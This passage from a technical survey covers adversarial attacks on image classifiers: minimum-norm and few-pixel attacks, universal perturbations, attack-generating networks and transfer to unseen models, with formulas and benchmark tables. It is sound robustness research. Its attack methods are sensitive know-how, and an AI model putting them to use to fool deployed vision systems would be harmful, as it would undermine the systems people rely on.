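| MNIST, distilled | 19 | 2.2 | 0.18 |
| CIFAR-10, undefended | 13 | 0.33 | 0.013 |
| CIFAR-10, distilled | 15 | 0.60 | 0.023 |

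Carlini and Wagner conclude that distillation adds almost no robustness. That is fair for MNIST, but on CIFAR-10 the L2 and L-infinity distances needed for an attack rose by about 80%. Even the increased L-infinity distance is only about six steps on the 255-step pixel scale, far less protection than the original success rates had suggested. Raising the distillation temperature T from 1 to 100 had cut the original attack's success rate on MNIST from 91% to 0.5%, but the distance the new L2 attack needed was uncorrelated with T.

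Dividing the scores by T makes L-BFGS work again but not FGSM, and Carlini and Wagner could not explain the difference.

### Faster attacks and an equal test

The Carlini and Wagner attack spends much of its running time searching for c. Later attacks avoid this search. DDN (2019), short for "decoupling direction and norm", takes a gradient step and then rescales the whole perturbation to a set L2 length. It shortens that length slightly when the image fools the model and lengthens it when the image doesn't. FMN (2021), the fast minimum-norm attack, extends this idea to all four norms and uses the linear distance formula to adjust the length before it has found an adversarial example. Like DeepFool, FAB, one of the four attacks in AutoAttack, projects onto an estimated boundary, but it also accounts for the pixel range and pulls each step back towards the original image.

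New attacks usually beat old ones in their designers' own tests, often while using more computation. *AttackBench* (Cinà, Rony and colleagues, 2024) gave 102 implementations of gradient attacks the same limit of 2,000 forward and backward passes per image. Fixed-budget attacks, which work within a set perturbation size, had to divide their passes among several sizes to find the smallest one that worked.

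The benchmark scores an attack by its "optimality". It takes the smallest perturbation that any attack found for each image and uses these to draw the lowest known curve of robust accuracy against perturbation budget. An attack scores 100% if its curve matches this one, and 0% if it finds no adversarial examples within the budget at which the lowest curve reaches zero. The scores below are for L2 attacks on three CIFAR-10 models, using one implementation of each attack.

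| Attack | Undefended | Adversarially trained | Obfuscated gradients |
|---|---|---|---|
| DDN | 98.0 | 96.6 | 83.2 |
| Auto-PGD | 97.9 | 96.0 | 92.8 |
| FMN | 97.6 | 96.4 | 83.7 |
| FAB | 96.8 | 93.6 | 1.4 |
| Carlini and Wagner | 96.0 | 94.4 | 79.0 |
| DeepFool | 67.2 | 50.0 | 1.2 |

On the first two models, DDN and FMN are only slightly better than the Carlini and Wagner attack, even though the benchmark cut the older attack's steps to fit the limit. DeepFool is clearly worse. On the model with obfuscated gradients, DeepFool and FAB fooled the network on more than 90% of images, but only with perturbations far larger than necessary. Both use the gradient's length to estimate the distance to the boundary, so a misleading gradient probably makes them move much too far. Cinà and colleagues found that nearly all the top attacks normalise or project the gradient, so its size doesn't determine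 the step. None of the top-ranked attacks kept a fixed step size.

On average over five CIFAR-10 models, DDN and Auto-PGD tied for first under L2 with 92.9%. A targeted form of Auto-PGD led under L-infinity with 97.6%, and PDPGD, a minimum-norm attack, led under L1 with 93.2%. So Auto-PGD, a fixed-budget attack, can find minimum perturbations about as well as attacks designed to do so, if it also searches over budgets.

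The choice of software could matter more than the choice of attack. Under L1, the original Auto-PGD scored 90.9%, but one library's version scored about 26% because it restarted the attack five times at each budget and ran out of passes. Several of the benchmark's researchers also helped to design DDN, FMN or σ-zero, which ranked first under L0, but they have published the benchmark's code so that others can check the rankings.

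### Why changing few pixels is a harder search

The L0 norm gives an attacker no gradient to follow, because it stays constant while the same features are changed and jumps by 1 when another feature changes. An attacker can still find the fewest changes that fool a linear classifier by taking features in order of how much each could lower the score. In a deep network, the effect of one pixel depends on the others, so the best pair may not include the best single pixel. A CIFAR-10 image has 1,024 pixels and about 9.3 trillion different sets of five, and the attacker also has to choose new colours for each set. Finding the smallest set of changes is NP-hard in general, so practical attacks use shortcuts.

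#### The saliency-map attack

The saliency-map attack, or JSMA, changes pixels two at a time. Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues introduced it in *The Limitations of Deep Learning in Adversarial Settings* (2015). For each pair of pixels, the attack uses gradients to estimate α, how fast the target class's score rises as both pixels increase, and β, how fast the sum of all the other scores rises. It considers only pairs with α > 0 and β < 0, and picks the one with the largest −αβ. For a pair with α = 3 and β = −2, −αβ is 6. A pair with α = 5 and β = 1 is excluded because it would also raise the sum of the other classes' scores. The attack sets the chosen pixels to an extreme value, recomputes the gradients, and repeats until it succeeds or reaches a limit on the number of pixels.

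In the tests by Carlini and Wagner, JSMA changed an average of 56 pixels to reach a random target on MNIST, and 58 on CIFAR-10. Their own L0 attack, which starts by allowing every pixel to change and then rules out the unimportant ones, needed 16 and 13. JSMA could not run on ImageNet because comparing all pairs would take about 2³⁶ operations per step. The L0 attack always succeeded there, changing 48 of the image's 89,401 pixels for the easiest of the sampled targets, 410 for a random one and 5,200 for the least likely class.

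#### One pixel

Su, Vargas and Sakurai (2017), in *One Pixel Attack for Fooling Deep Neural Networks*, allowed the attacker to change a single pixel to any colour. Their search method, differential evolution, needs only the network's probabilities. Each candidate is a list of five numbers, two for the pixel's position and three for its colour. The survey *Threat of Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning in Computer Vision* (2018) gives the number of candidates as 400. The search makes each new candidate by adding a scaled difference between two existing candidates to a third. The new candidate replaces its parent if it does better, for instance by lowering the probability of the true class.

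Success rates varied widely with the data. *A Review of Adversarial Attacks in Computer Vision* (2023) lists untargeted success rates of 64% to 72% for three networks on Kaggle's version of the CIFAR-10 test set, but only 23% to 35% on the original CIFAR-10, where the attack had tighter conditions. On ImageNet, the rate was 16% against AlexNet. Su and colleagues report an average confidence of 73% in the wrong class on the Kaggle images and 23% on ImageNet. The low confidence on ImageNet suggests that many of those images were already close to a boundary. The rates may also depend on which images are counted. *Understanding the One-Pixel Attack* (2019), which reused the search settings, counted only images that the network had classified correctly before the attack.

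#### SparseFool and σ-zero

SparseFool (2019) uses DeepFool to find a nearby point on the boundary and treats the boundary there as flat. It then changes the features with the largest weights, moving each as far as its range allows before changing the next. This is the L1 solution from the linear example, with limits added on each coordinate.

*σ-zero* (Cinà, Villani and colleagues, 2024) replaces the L0 count with a smooth approximation, Σ δᵢ²/(δᵢ² + σ), where δᵢ is the change to feature i and σ is 0.001. A change of 0.5 adds 0.996 to this sum, a change of 0.01 adds 0.09, and an unchanged value adds nothing. The attack divides the sum by the number of features, adds it to a margin loss, and follows the gradient. The gradient steps alone would change every feature slightly, so after each step the attack cancels all changes smaller than a threshold. It raises the threshold while the image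 fools the model and lowers it otherwise. The same settings worked for every model in the tests.

The next table gives the median number of changed colour values, not pixels, for attacks limited to 1,000 steps. The "boundary attack" here is the Brendel and Bethge attack, which starts from an image the model already gets wrong and follows the decision boundary towards the original.

| Model | SparseFool | FMN | Boundary attack | σ-zero |
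|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, adversarially trained | 463 | 24 | 89 | 9 |
| CIFAR-10, trained against L2 and L-infinity attacks | 3,072 | 26 | 16 | 11 |
| CIFAR-10, trained against L1 attacks | 3,072 | 52 | 34 | 32 |
| ImageNet, undefended ResNet-18 | – | 12 | 7 | 5 |
| ImageNet, adversarially trained transformer | – | 58 | 31 | 23 |

The figure of 3,072 means that SparseFool typically changed every value in the image or found no smaller perturbation. The boundary attack comes closest to σ-zero on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, but it took 232 seconds per image on the ResNet-18, compared with 1.2 for σ-zero. In the medians, an image that the model already misclassifies counts as needing no change, so a less accurate model looks easier to attack.

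Cinà and colleagues also compared σ-zero with attacks that have a fixed L0 budget, and σ-zero did best in 17 of 18 settings. In AttackBench, it scored 98.4% on CIFAR-10 and 99.8% on ImageNet, while FMN, the next-best L0 attack on CIFAR-10, scored 85.3%. σ-zero was thus the strongest L0 attack under equal budgets in 2024. The comparison predates methods such as the one in *Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss* (2026), which is designed to test robustness to changes in a few whole pixels.

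A perturbation with a low L0 count can still be easy to see. JSMA sets pixels to 0 or 255, and the one-pixel attack allows any colour. The threshold in σ-zero starts at 0.3, or about 76 steps out of 255, so the changes it keeps tend to be large. Allowing more pixels can make the result less visible. *Attacking Convolutional Neural Network using Differential Evolution* (2018) changes five pixels and penalises large changes during the search, which lowers the average change to about 19 steps per colour value. *A Versatile Framework for Designing Group-Sparse Adversarial Attacks* (2025) controls the size of each pixel's change directly and can restrict the changes to a few groups of pixels.

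## One perturbation for many images, and networks that generate attacks

The attacks on deep networks described so far compute a new perturbation for every image. In *Universal adversarial perturbations*, Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues (2016) found that a single small perturbation can change a network's answer on most photographs. The attacker computes it once, with full access to a network, and then adds it to each new image.

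A perturbation v is universal if its norm stays within a budget and it changes the network's label on at least a chosen share of images. The fooling rate is the share of images whose label changes, whether or not the original label was correct.

### Building a universal perturbation

The attack starts with v = 0 and a set of training images:

1. Take the next image x. If the network already labels x + v differently from x, leave v as it is.
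2. Otherwise, use DeepFool to find the smallest extra change that alters the label of x + v, and add it to v.
3. If v now exceeds the budget, project it back.
4. Go through the whole set again until v fools the desired share of it.

Simply summing the separate adversarial perturbations of all the images gives a much lower fooling rate at the same size.

Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues computed perturbations from 10,000 ImageNet training images and tested them on the 50,000 validation images. They limited each perturbation to an L-infinity norm of 10 on the 0-to-255 scale or an L2 norm of 2,000, about 4% of the norm of an average image. The table gives fooling rates in per cent. The last column shows how well each L-infinity perturbation worked on the other five networks.

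| Network attacked | L2 | L-infinity | L-infinity, on the other five |
|---|---|---|---|
| CaffeNet | 85.6 | 93.3 | 39.9 to 74.0 |
| VGG-F | 87.0 | 93.7 | 42.1 to 71.8 |
| VGG-16 | 90.3 | 78.3 | 55.8 to 73.1 |
| VGG-19 | 84.5 | 77.8 | 53.6 to 73.5 |
| GoogLeNet | 82.0 | 78.9 | 39.2 to 46.2 |
| ResNet-152 | 88.5 | 84.0 | 45.5 to 50.5 |

A perturbation made for VGG-19 changed more than half the labels on every other network. The rate was highest on VGG-16, which has nearly the same design.

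The attack also works with few images. A perturbation computed from 500 images, fewer than one for each of ImageNet's 1,000 classes, fooled GoogLeNet on more than 30% of the validation set. *Threat of Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning in Computer Vision* describes another method that needs only a few images and derives the perturbation from the matrix of derivatives of a network's internal features.

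Retraining on perturbed images gave little protection. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues trained VGG-F for five more passes through the data, adding one of ten universal perturbations to about half the images. A new perturbation made for the retrained network still fooled it 76.2% of the time, down from 93.7%. After a second round the rate was 80.0%, and further rounds did not bring it below 76.2%. One reason may be that a network has many universal perturbations. Shuffling the training images produced five perturbations for GoogLeNet that were almost perpendicular to one another.

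### Shared directions in the decision boundary

A universal perturbation with an L2 norm of 2,000 fooled CaffeNet on 85% of images, while random noise of the same size fooled it on only 10%. If the decision boundaries near different images had unrelated orientations, the best universal perturbation would do little better than noise. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues therefore looked for directions shared by many parts of the boundary.

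The smallest perturbation that takes an image to the decision boundary is perpendicular (normal) to the boundary at the point where it arrives. "Universal adversarial perturbations" computed this perturbation for many validation images, scaled each one to length 1, and made them the columns of a matrix. The matrix's singular values show how the normals spread over perpendicular directions. For a linear classifier with two classes, all the normals lie along one line, so only one singular value is nonzero. For random directions, the singular values fall slowly. CaffeNet's fell quickly, so most of its normals lie close to a subspace with far fewer dimensions than image space.

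To test whether this subspace explains the attack, they picked a random vector of norm 2,000 from the span of the first 100 singular vectors. It fooled CaffeNet on nearly 38% of images not used to compute the subspace. The shared directions therefore matter, but choosing one at random is far less effective than the full attack, which searches for the best one and reaches 85%.

### The perturbation as a feature

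Zhang, Benz and colleagues (2020), in *Understanding Adversarial Examples from the Mutual Influence of Images and Perturbations*, propose that a universal perturbation contains strong features of its own and that the image acts as noise. They feed the network the image, the perturbation and their sum separately, and record all the class scores for each. They measure how closely the scores for the sum correlate with the scores for each part.

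They first checked the method on pairs of ordinary photographs added together. In 445 of 1,000 pairs, VGG-19 gave the sum the same label as one of the two photographs. In 96% of those cases, that photograph had the higher correlation.

When a universal perturbation designed to make VGG-19 classify images as "sea lion" was added to an image, the network's scores for the sum followed its scores for the perturbation alone and had almost no correlation with its scores for the image alone. A PGD perturbation made for one image gave the opposite result. The network responded to that perturbation alone as it would to noise, and predicted the target class only when the perturbation was combined with its image. Untargeted universal perturbations also influenced the scores more than the image did, but by a smaller margin.

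#### Which tests tell the accounts apart?

The two accounts are compatible, since the directions that many boundary normals share could also be the directions in which some class's features grow. They differ on the role of the images used to compute the perturbation. In the first account, the perturbation fits the boundary around those images. In the second, the images are only a background that the perturbation must stand out against, so other images should work equally well.

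Zhang and colleagues tried this by computing targeted perturbations from photographs in other collections. Against GoogLeNet, the average success rate over eight targets was 58.9% to 60.0%, whether the images came from ImageNet, two object-detection datasets or a dataset of scenes. This supports the second account, although boundary normals near other photographs may lie in the same subspace. White images and Gaussian noise worked less well as backgrounds than photographs did.

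A feature of a class should still work when only part of it is present or when it is moved. Park, Wei and colleagues (2021), in *On Distinctive Properties of Universal Perturbations*, tested both on a version of ImageNet with ten broad classes. They cut random 80 × 80 patches out of targeted universal perturbations and found that the most effective patches looked most like the target class, such as a bird or a cat's head. When they shifted whole perturbations by more than eight pixels, the success rate of ordinary targeted perturbations fell to chance level (10%), but universal ones kept some of their effect.

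Two other results are evidence against these patterns being general features of a class, since the patterns rarely produce their target label on a different network. When Zhang and colleagues added GoogLeNet's "sea lion" perturbation to images for AlexNet, it changed 53% of the labels but produced "sea lion" only 0.02% of the time. Of the other transfers they tried, only those between VGG-16 and VGG-19 produced the target label more than 2% of the time.

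Park and colleagues measured how much a network could learn from the perturbations alone. They gave each training image a random new label and added a perturbation aimed at that label, so only the perturbation carried information about the label. A network trained on ordinary perturbations then classified 74.5% of unaltered test images correctly, compared with 23.2% for one trained on universal perturbations. Universal perturbations look more like their target class to people, but they contain much less information that helps a network recognise that class.

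The feature account therefore fits targeted perturbations best when they are applied to the network they were made for. For the original attack's untargeted perturbations, the subspace test is still the more direct evidence.

### Attacks without the victim's training data

An attacker may have the network but not its training images. Fast Feature Fool, an early method for this case, uses no images. It looks for a perturbation that produces large activations in every layer when fed to the network alone. GD-UAP is another data-free method. AAA trains a network to generate artificial images and computes the perturbation from those. The table gives untargeted fooling rates (in per cent) that Zhang and colleagues collected for an L-infinity budget of 10.

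| Method | Images used | AlexNet | GoogLeNet | VGG-16 | ResNet-152 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original universal attack | ImageNet | 93.3 | 78.9 | 78.3 | 84.0 |
| Zhang and colleagues | ImageNet | 96.2 | 88.9 | 94.3 | 90.1 |
| Fast Feature Fool | none | 80.9 | 56.4 | 47.1 | – |
| GD-UAP | none | 87.0 | 71.4 | 63.1 | 37.3 |
| AAA | artificial | 89.0 | 75.3 | 71.6 | 60.7 |
| Zhang and colleagues | COCO photographs | 89.9 | 76.8 | 92.2 | 79.9 |

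The method in the last row performs nearly as well as the original attack and beats it on VGG-16. Zhang and colleagues list this method as data-free, but it needs photographs, though not the victim model's. The perturbations in that row were also targeted, which puts them at a slight disadvantage in the comparison.

### Networks trained to attack

An attacker can also train a second network, a generator, to produce the perturbations. Training uses gradients through the victim classifier, whose weights stay fixed. Afterwards the generator produces a perturbation for each image in one forward pass, without access to the victim.

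Baluja and Fischer (2017), in *Adversarial Transformation Networks*, train one generator g for each target class t. For an image x and a victim f that outputs probabilities, they minimise

β·L2(g(x), x) + L2(f(g(x)), r(f(x), t)).

The first term keeps the output close to the original image. The second pulls the victim's probabilities towards an altered version of its original ones. The function r produces this version by setting the target class's probability to 1.5 times the highest one and rescaling the list to sum to 1. If the victim gave three classes 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1 and the third is the target, the new list is about 0.36, 0.10 and 0.54. Keeping the other classes in their original order should require less change to the image. Training doesn't require true labels.

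The weight β sets the balance between attack success and visibility. On MNIST, lowering β from 0.01 to 0.001 raised one generator's success rate from 69.1% to 95.9%, but the digits resembled the originals less.

Poursaeed, Katsman and colleagues (2017), in *Generative Adversarial Perturbations*, set a hard limit on the perturbation's size instead. They scale the generator's output to fit the limit, add it to the image and clip the result to the valid pixel range, so the loss only has to measure whether the victim is fooled. For a targeted attack, the loss is the logarithm of the victim's cross-entropy with respect to the target class. An untargeted attack can use the least likely class as the target, or minimise the negative logarithm of the cross-entropy with respect to the true class. The generator produces an image-specific perturbation if it receives the image as input, and a universal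 one if it always receives the same random pattern.

*Generating Adversarial Examples with Adversarial Networks* (Xiao et al., 2018) describes AdvGAN, which adds a discriminator, a network that learns to tell altered images from real ones. The generator's loss rewards fooling both the victim and the discriminator, and penalises perturbations above a chosen L2 size. Poursaeed and colleagues also added a discriminator's loss to their own, but it made the results worse.

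Generators can produce many universal perturbations too. *NAG* (2017) trained a generator to fool seven networks at once. Four of its perturbations, added to the same photograph, made GoogLeNet give four different wrong labels. According to *Learning Universal Adversarial Perturbations with Generative Models* (2017), NAG's loss includes a term for diversity, so that the generator doesn't keep producing the same few successful perturbations.

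#### Success and cost

The generators of Poursaeed and colleagues, with an L-infinity budget of 10, made Inception v3 output the chosen class on 89.1% of images, averaged over ten targets. A single universal perturbation did so on 52.0%. In untargeted attacks, the per-image generator reduced Inception v3's accuracy to 1.7% at a budget of 10 and 13.7% at a budget of 7. For universal perturbations with an L2 budget of 2,000, their generators had a higher fooling rate than the iterative attack of Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues on VGG-19 (94.9% against 84.5%) but a lower one on ResNet-152 (79.5% against 88.5%).

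Generators can also fail to learn a stronger attack that they could produce. On VGG-16, the per-image generator fooled the network 80.8% of the time, while the universal perturbation from the same paper fooled it 83.7% of the time. The per-image generator could have matched that rate by ignoring its input and always producing the universal perturbation.

Once trained, a generator produces attacks quickly. Poursaeed and colleagues report 0.28 milliseconds per image on a graphics card, while the Carlini and Wagner attack can take minutes. Baluja and Fischer trained each of their ImageNet generators for 6,400 steps of 20 images, which took hours, compared with weeks to train the victim. Each generator therefore required gradients through the victim for 128,000 images. An iterative attack that takes ten steps per image would compute as many gradients on 12,800 images, so a generator saves gradient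 computations only if it attacks more images than that. This estimate leaves out the generator's own computation and the search for good settings, and each new target class needs another generator.

#### When the victim changes

A generator learns the weaknesses of the networks it was trained against. Baluja and Fischer tested their MNIST generators on five classifiers. The success rates below are in per cent, and an asterisk marks a classifier used to train the generator. Classifier B has the same design as A but started from different random weights.

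| Generator trained on | A | B | C | D | E |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One classifier | 82.5* | 15.7 | 16.1 | 7.7 | 28.9 |
| Three classifiers | 93.6* | 34.7 | 88.1* | 82.7* | 64.1 |

Retraining the victim from new random weights therefore defeated most of the attack. Training the attack on three classifiers more than doubled its success rate on the two unseen ones, but that rate stayed below the rate on the three used in training. The gain was smaller for universal perturbations on ImageNet, where Poursaeed and colleagues fooled ResNet-152 54.1% of the time after training against both VGG-16 and VGG-19, and 52.2% of the time after training against VGG-16 alone.

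Iterative attacks also succeed less often on new victim models. In *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification* (Wang, Ge and colleagues, 2026), the basic iterative method fooled ResNet-50, the model it attacked, 99.6% of the time, but fooled VGG-16 only 36.5% of the time. An attacker who gains access to the new model can start an iterative attack on it at once, but would have to retrain a generator first.

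A generator can transfer to new kinds of images as well as to new victim classifiers. In *Cross-Domain Transferability of Adversarial Perturbations* (2019), Naseer and colleagues trained generators on paintings, cartoons or medical images and used them to alter photographs for ImageNet classifiers. This extends Zhang and colleagues' use of proxy images, since the training images need not be photographs of everyday scenes.

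Wang and colleagues reviewed more than a hundred transfer attacks and sorted them into six classes, one of which is generators. When they retested published attacks under common settings, some failed to beat established baselines, so success rates reported in the paper that introduced a generator are weak evidence that it outperforms other attacks.

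## Transfer between independently trained models

An attacker who cannot inspect or query a model can still make adversarial examples against a surrogate and submit them to the target model. Szegedy and colleagues found in 2013 that some such examples fool networks the attacker has never seen. The review *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019) distinguishes transfer between models of one kind, between learning methods (from an SVM to a deep network, for example) and between tasks such as segmentation and object detection. Most experiments use image classifiers trained on the same or similar data.

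### The angle between two gradients

If the surrogate and the victim are both linear near an image, a step of L2 length ε along the surrogate's loss gradient moves the image ε cos θ closer to the victim's decision boundary, where θ is the angle between the two models' gradients. If the boundary is 0.2 away and cos θ = 0.25, the attacker needs ε = 0.2/0.25 = 0.8, four times what a white-box attacker needs.

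A cosine of 0.25 is about 14 times the typical cosine between two random directions in the 3,072-dimensional space of CIFAR-10 images, which is about 1/√3072 ≈ 0.018. If the surrogate's cosine were only 0.018, the attacker would need a step of about 11.

The norm determines which differences between the surrogate's and victim's weights weaken a transferred attack. Take the victim from the three-feature example, with weights (1, 3, −2), and a surrogate with weights (2, 1, −1). An L-infinity attacker uses only the signs of the weights, which agree, so the attack keeps its full white-box effect. An L2 attacker gets 76% of the white-box effect, which is the cosine between the two weight vectors. An L1 attacker puts the whole perturbation on the first feature, where the surrogate's weight is largest. The victim's weight there is 1, compared with 3 on the second feature, so the attacker gets a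 third of the white-box effect.

Demontis, Melis and colleagues (2018), in *Why Do Adversarial Attacks Transfer?*, apply this argument to any model with a gradient. For a small L2 perturbation, the victim's loss rises by about

ε · ‖∇J‖ · cos θ,

where ∇J is the victim's own loss gradient. The size of that gradient measures how vulnerable the victim is to anyone, and the cosine measures how good the surrogate is. They add a third quantity, the variance of the surrogate's loss at a given point when the surrogate is retrained on other samples of the same data. If the loss changes a lot, its peaks move too, and an example that sits on one of them may have no effect on another model.

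In one experiment, researchers trained victim models and the surrogates used to attack them on separate sets of 5,900 handwritten 8s and 9s, without querying the victims. They used six learning methods and trained a more and a less complex version of each, mostly by varying the regularisation, the penalty that keeps a model simple. Attacks crafted on simpler surrogates transferred better on average, and surrogates trained on a fifth of the data did about as well as those trained on all of it. Simpler victims were harder to fool because their gradients were smaller. When the surrogate's and victim's gradients were more closely aligned, as measured by the cosine between them, the transfer attack tended to achieve a larger share of the error caused by a white-box attack, which has full access to the victim.

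In the 2013 cross-model table, the examples made for the strongly regularised classifier transferred best, but they were also larger. Size was not the only reason, because when Demontis and colleagues gave every surrogate the same limit on perturbation size, examples made on the strongly regularised ones still transferred better.

The robustness of random forests depends heavily on the norm used to limit the attack. In one tree, a node separated the digits 8 and 9 by checking whether a pixel was above 0.002, and the attack crossed that threshold by raising the pixel from 0 to 0.028. An L2 attack changes almost every pixel, so it is likely to cross a threshold like this in every tree. On Android malware, where the attack could only add a few features, the forests were much more robust.

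The theory has practical limits. A black-box attacker can't compute the cosine because it requires the victim's gradient. Gradient size and loss variance are comparable only between models trained by the same method. Logistic regression had the largest gradients in the digit test but was not the easiest model to fool.

### Shared directions

Two models may share many adversarial directions, but a cosine describes only one. *The Space of Transferable Adversarial Examples* (Tramèr, Papernot and colleagues, 2017) counts these directions by looking for perpendicular perturbations that each raise the loss enough to fool the model. If each perturbation must achieve at least a fraction α of the rise that the gradient direction gives, there can be at most 1/α² of them, because the squared cosines of perpendicular directions with the gradient can't sum to more than 1. For example, if each must achieve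 at least a fifth of that rise, there can be at most 25.

"The Space of Transferable Adversarial Examples" reports that, with an L2 budget of 5 on MNIST, a fully connected network had an average of 44 orthogonal adversarial directions, of which 25 also fooled a deeper network. Random perturbations of the same size drawn from the space these directions span fooled the source network 99% of the time and the deeper one 89% of the time. Between convolutional networks, only two of about 15 directions transferred.

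They also measured how far apart two models' decision boundaries are along the line from an image to its adversarial example. For two undefended networks, the image was on average 1.64 from the source model's boundary, and the two boundaries were 0.32 apart. An attacker who slightly overshoots the source model's boundary will therefore often cross the other one too. For most pairs of models, the boundaries were also close together in random directions and toward a real image from another class.

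Adversarial examples transfer between models partly because of the data. Tramèr and colleagues shifted handwritten 3s towards the average 7, and 7s towards the average 3, without using any model. A shift of L2 length 4 reduced a linear classifier's accuracy from 98.2% to 39%, a fully connected network's from 99.3% to 43% and a convolutional network's from 99.9% to 76%. People could still read the digits easily, though some images showed a faint trace of the other digit. All three models had learned to rely partly on the difference between the two averages.

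Two accurate models can both be vulnerable to adversarial examples without sharing weaknesses. Tramèr and colleagues took images of 3s and 7s and set two pixels near the centre of each image to opposite signs in the 3s and equal signs in the 7s. This cue depends on the product of the two pixel values, so a quadratic model can classify perfectly with it, but a linear model can't use it. Before the change, more than 60% of adversarial examples transferred between the two models. Afterwards, a small perturbation could still fool each model, but neither model's perturbations worked on the other.

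### Features that people do not use

The special pixels are an artificial case of something that may be common in real images. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (2019), Ilyas and colleagues argued that images contain patterns that reliably predict the class but that people don't notice or use. In their account, networks with different designs and training sets learn the same patterns because they are useful, so a perturbation that alters those patterns fools all of the networks. According to *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* (2020), a philosophical paper on the debate, several groups published replies, and even those who had doubted the results largely replicated and extended them.

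The relabelling experiment by Park and colleagues supports this view. A network could learn to classify unaltered images from adversarial perturbations alone, so the perturbations must have contained patterns that also occur in real images of the classes it learned.

This account fits the measurements of gradients and boundaries well. If two models rely on the same pattern, both gradients have a component along it, which raises the cosine between them. Several shared patterns give several shared directions. But the account doesn't predict how many patterns a given pair of models will share, or explain why two convolutional networks trained on the same digits had so few directions in common. The alignment formula gives a number for each pair, but it doesn't explain where the alignment comes from, and it holds only where the loss is roughly linear.

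*Delving into Transferable Adversarial Examples and Black-box Attacks* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2016) studied large ImageNet models and found that untargeted examples transfer much more readily than targeted ones, according to the survey *Adversarial Examples* (2017). Part of the reason is that an untargeted example only has to leave the victim model's region for the true class, in any direction, while a targeted one has to reach the region for one chosen class out of a thousand. The experiments on alignment and shared directions do little to explain this difference, because Demontis and colleagues used two classes, where there is only one wrong answer, and Tramèr and colleagues counted any error as a success.

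This result is hard to explain under the feature account. If a perturbation aimed at "ostrich" contains a pattern that many networks associate with ostriches, other networks should also classify the image as an ostrich. Most of the perturbation may consist of patterns that only the surrogate associates with the target, even though shared patterns exist.

### Making examples transfer better

Adversarial examples made with the basic iterative method transfer poorly. In the February 2026 benchmark by Wang and colleagues, a single FGSM step fooled VGG-16 more often than ten iterative steps did, although it fooled the surrogate, ResNet-50, only about half as often. Repeated steps adapt the perturbation to details of the surrogate's loss that other networks don't share, which researchers call overfitting to the surrogate. The methods below try to prevent this, and attackers can combine most of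 them. Generators can overfit in the same way.

**Momentum.** The attack keeps a running total of its gradients and steps in the direction of the total's sign:

g_{t+1} = μ·g_t + ∇J(x_t)/‖∇J(x_t)‖₁, x_{t+1} = clip(x_t + α·sign(g_{t+1})).

Suppose μ is 1 and one pixel's scaled gradients are 3, −1 and −1 over three steps. The basic method raises the pixel once and lowers it twice. With momentum, the running totals are 3, 2 and 1, so the pixel rises at every step. Gradients that point the same way at every step add up, while fluctuations along the path partly cancel.

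**Averaging over nearby points.** Instead of the gradient at the current image, the attack uses

g = (1/N) Σ ∇J(x_t + uᵢ),

where the uᵢ are small random shifts. The victim's loss only roughly resembles the surrogate's, so a narrow peak on the surrogate may not exist on the victim, while a broad one probably does. Variance tuning, or VMI-FGSM, adds the difference between this average and the gradient at x_t to a momentum attack. GRA also penalises gradient signs that flip between steps. MEF looks for an image whose loss stays high even at the worst point nearby.

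**Random transformations.** The gradient is averaged over altered copies of the whole image:

g = (1/N) Σ ∇ₓJ(Tᵢ(x_t)).

Each transformation Tᵢ might resize and pad the image, as in the diverse inputs method (DIM), or shuffle and rotate its blocks. The object remains recognisable after these changes, so a perturbation that works on all the transformed copies depends less on the exact positions where the surrogate detects each detail. Another method, OPS, combines transformations with random perturbations.

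**Intermediate features.** Some attacks replace the usual loss with one computed inside the network. The feature importance-aware attack (FIA) minimises

Σ wₖφₖ(x′),

where φₖ is an activation in a middle layer and wₖ is its estimated importance to the original class, averaged over randomly masked copies of the image. The reasoning is that different networks' middle layers respond to similar parts of an object, whereas the final scores depend more on how each network combines them. BFA refines the weights to suppress features that are specific to the surrogate.

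**Changed backward passes.** In a residual network, each block adds a correction F(z) to its input z, so its derivative is 1 + F′(z). The skip gradient method (SGM) replaces this with

1 + γF′(z), with γ between 0 and 1.

For two blocks, the product is 1 + γF₁′ + γF₂′ + γ²F₁′F₂′. Terms that pass through more of the surrogate's own layers shrink more, so the gradient becomes less specific to that network. The surrogate's predictions don't change. Related methods retrain the surrogate. DRA, for instance, fine-tunes it so that its gradients follow the distribution of real images in each class.

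**Ensembles.** The attacker can maximise a joint loss over several surrogates,

J(Σ wₖpₖ(x′), y),

where pₖ is the list of probabilities from model k and the weights wₖ sum to 1. A perturbation that fools several networks is less likely to depend on the peculiarities of one. Liu and colleagues proposed this approach to make targeted examples transfer, and later versions average the models' scores or losses instead.

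### A common test for transfer attacks

Wang and colleagues tested attacks on 1,000 ImageNet-style images, with an L-infinity perturbation limit of 16/255. Untargeted attacks took ten steps, and all attacks used ResNet-50 as the surrogate unless otherwise noted. The victims included other convolutional networks, vision transformers (which process an image as a sequence of patches) and five defences.

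The table gives untargeted success rates in per cent. ViT is a vision transformer, "AT" is an adversarially trained model, and DiffPure uses a generative model to try to remove perturbations before classifying the image. The attacks from DIM downwards, except OPS and DRA, use momentum either by design or by default. An asterisk marks a model used to make the examples.

| Attack | Approach | ResNet-50 | VGG-16 | ViT | AT | DiffPure |
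|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | one step | 49.2* | 54.6 | 11.9 | 40.0 | 15.8 |
| Basic iterative | ten steps | 99.6* | 36.5 | 7.5 | 39.7 | 8.7 |
| MI-FGSM | momentum | 99.9* | 57.9 | 14.5 | 40.6 | 13.3 |
| VMI-FGSM | nearby points | 99.6* | 70.8 | 31.9 | 41.9 | 22.9 |
| GRA | nearby points | 97.5* | 84.6 | 46.3 | 49.7 | 41.3 |
| MEF | nearby points | 99.3* | 95.3 | 68.4 | 47.6 | 44.3 |
| DIM | transformations | 98.7* | 71.0 | 27.5 | 41.4 | 19.9 |
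| OPS | transformations | 99.8* | 98.8 | 90.6 | 60.9 | 88.9 |
| FIA | features | 98.0* | 71.2 | 12.6 | 41.1 | 12.1 |
| BFA | features | 98.4* | 94.1 | 52.7 | 44.6 | 26.0 |
| SGM | backward pass | 100.0* | 73.2 | 18.9 | 41.3 | 15.0 |
| DRA | retrained surrogate | 94.3* | 96.8 | 75.3 | 70.8 | 75.3 |
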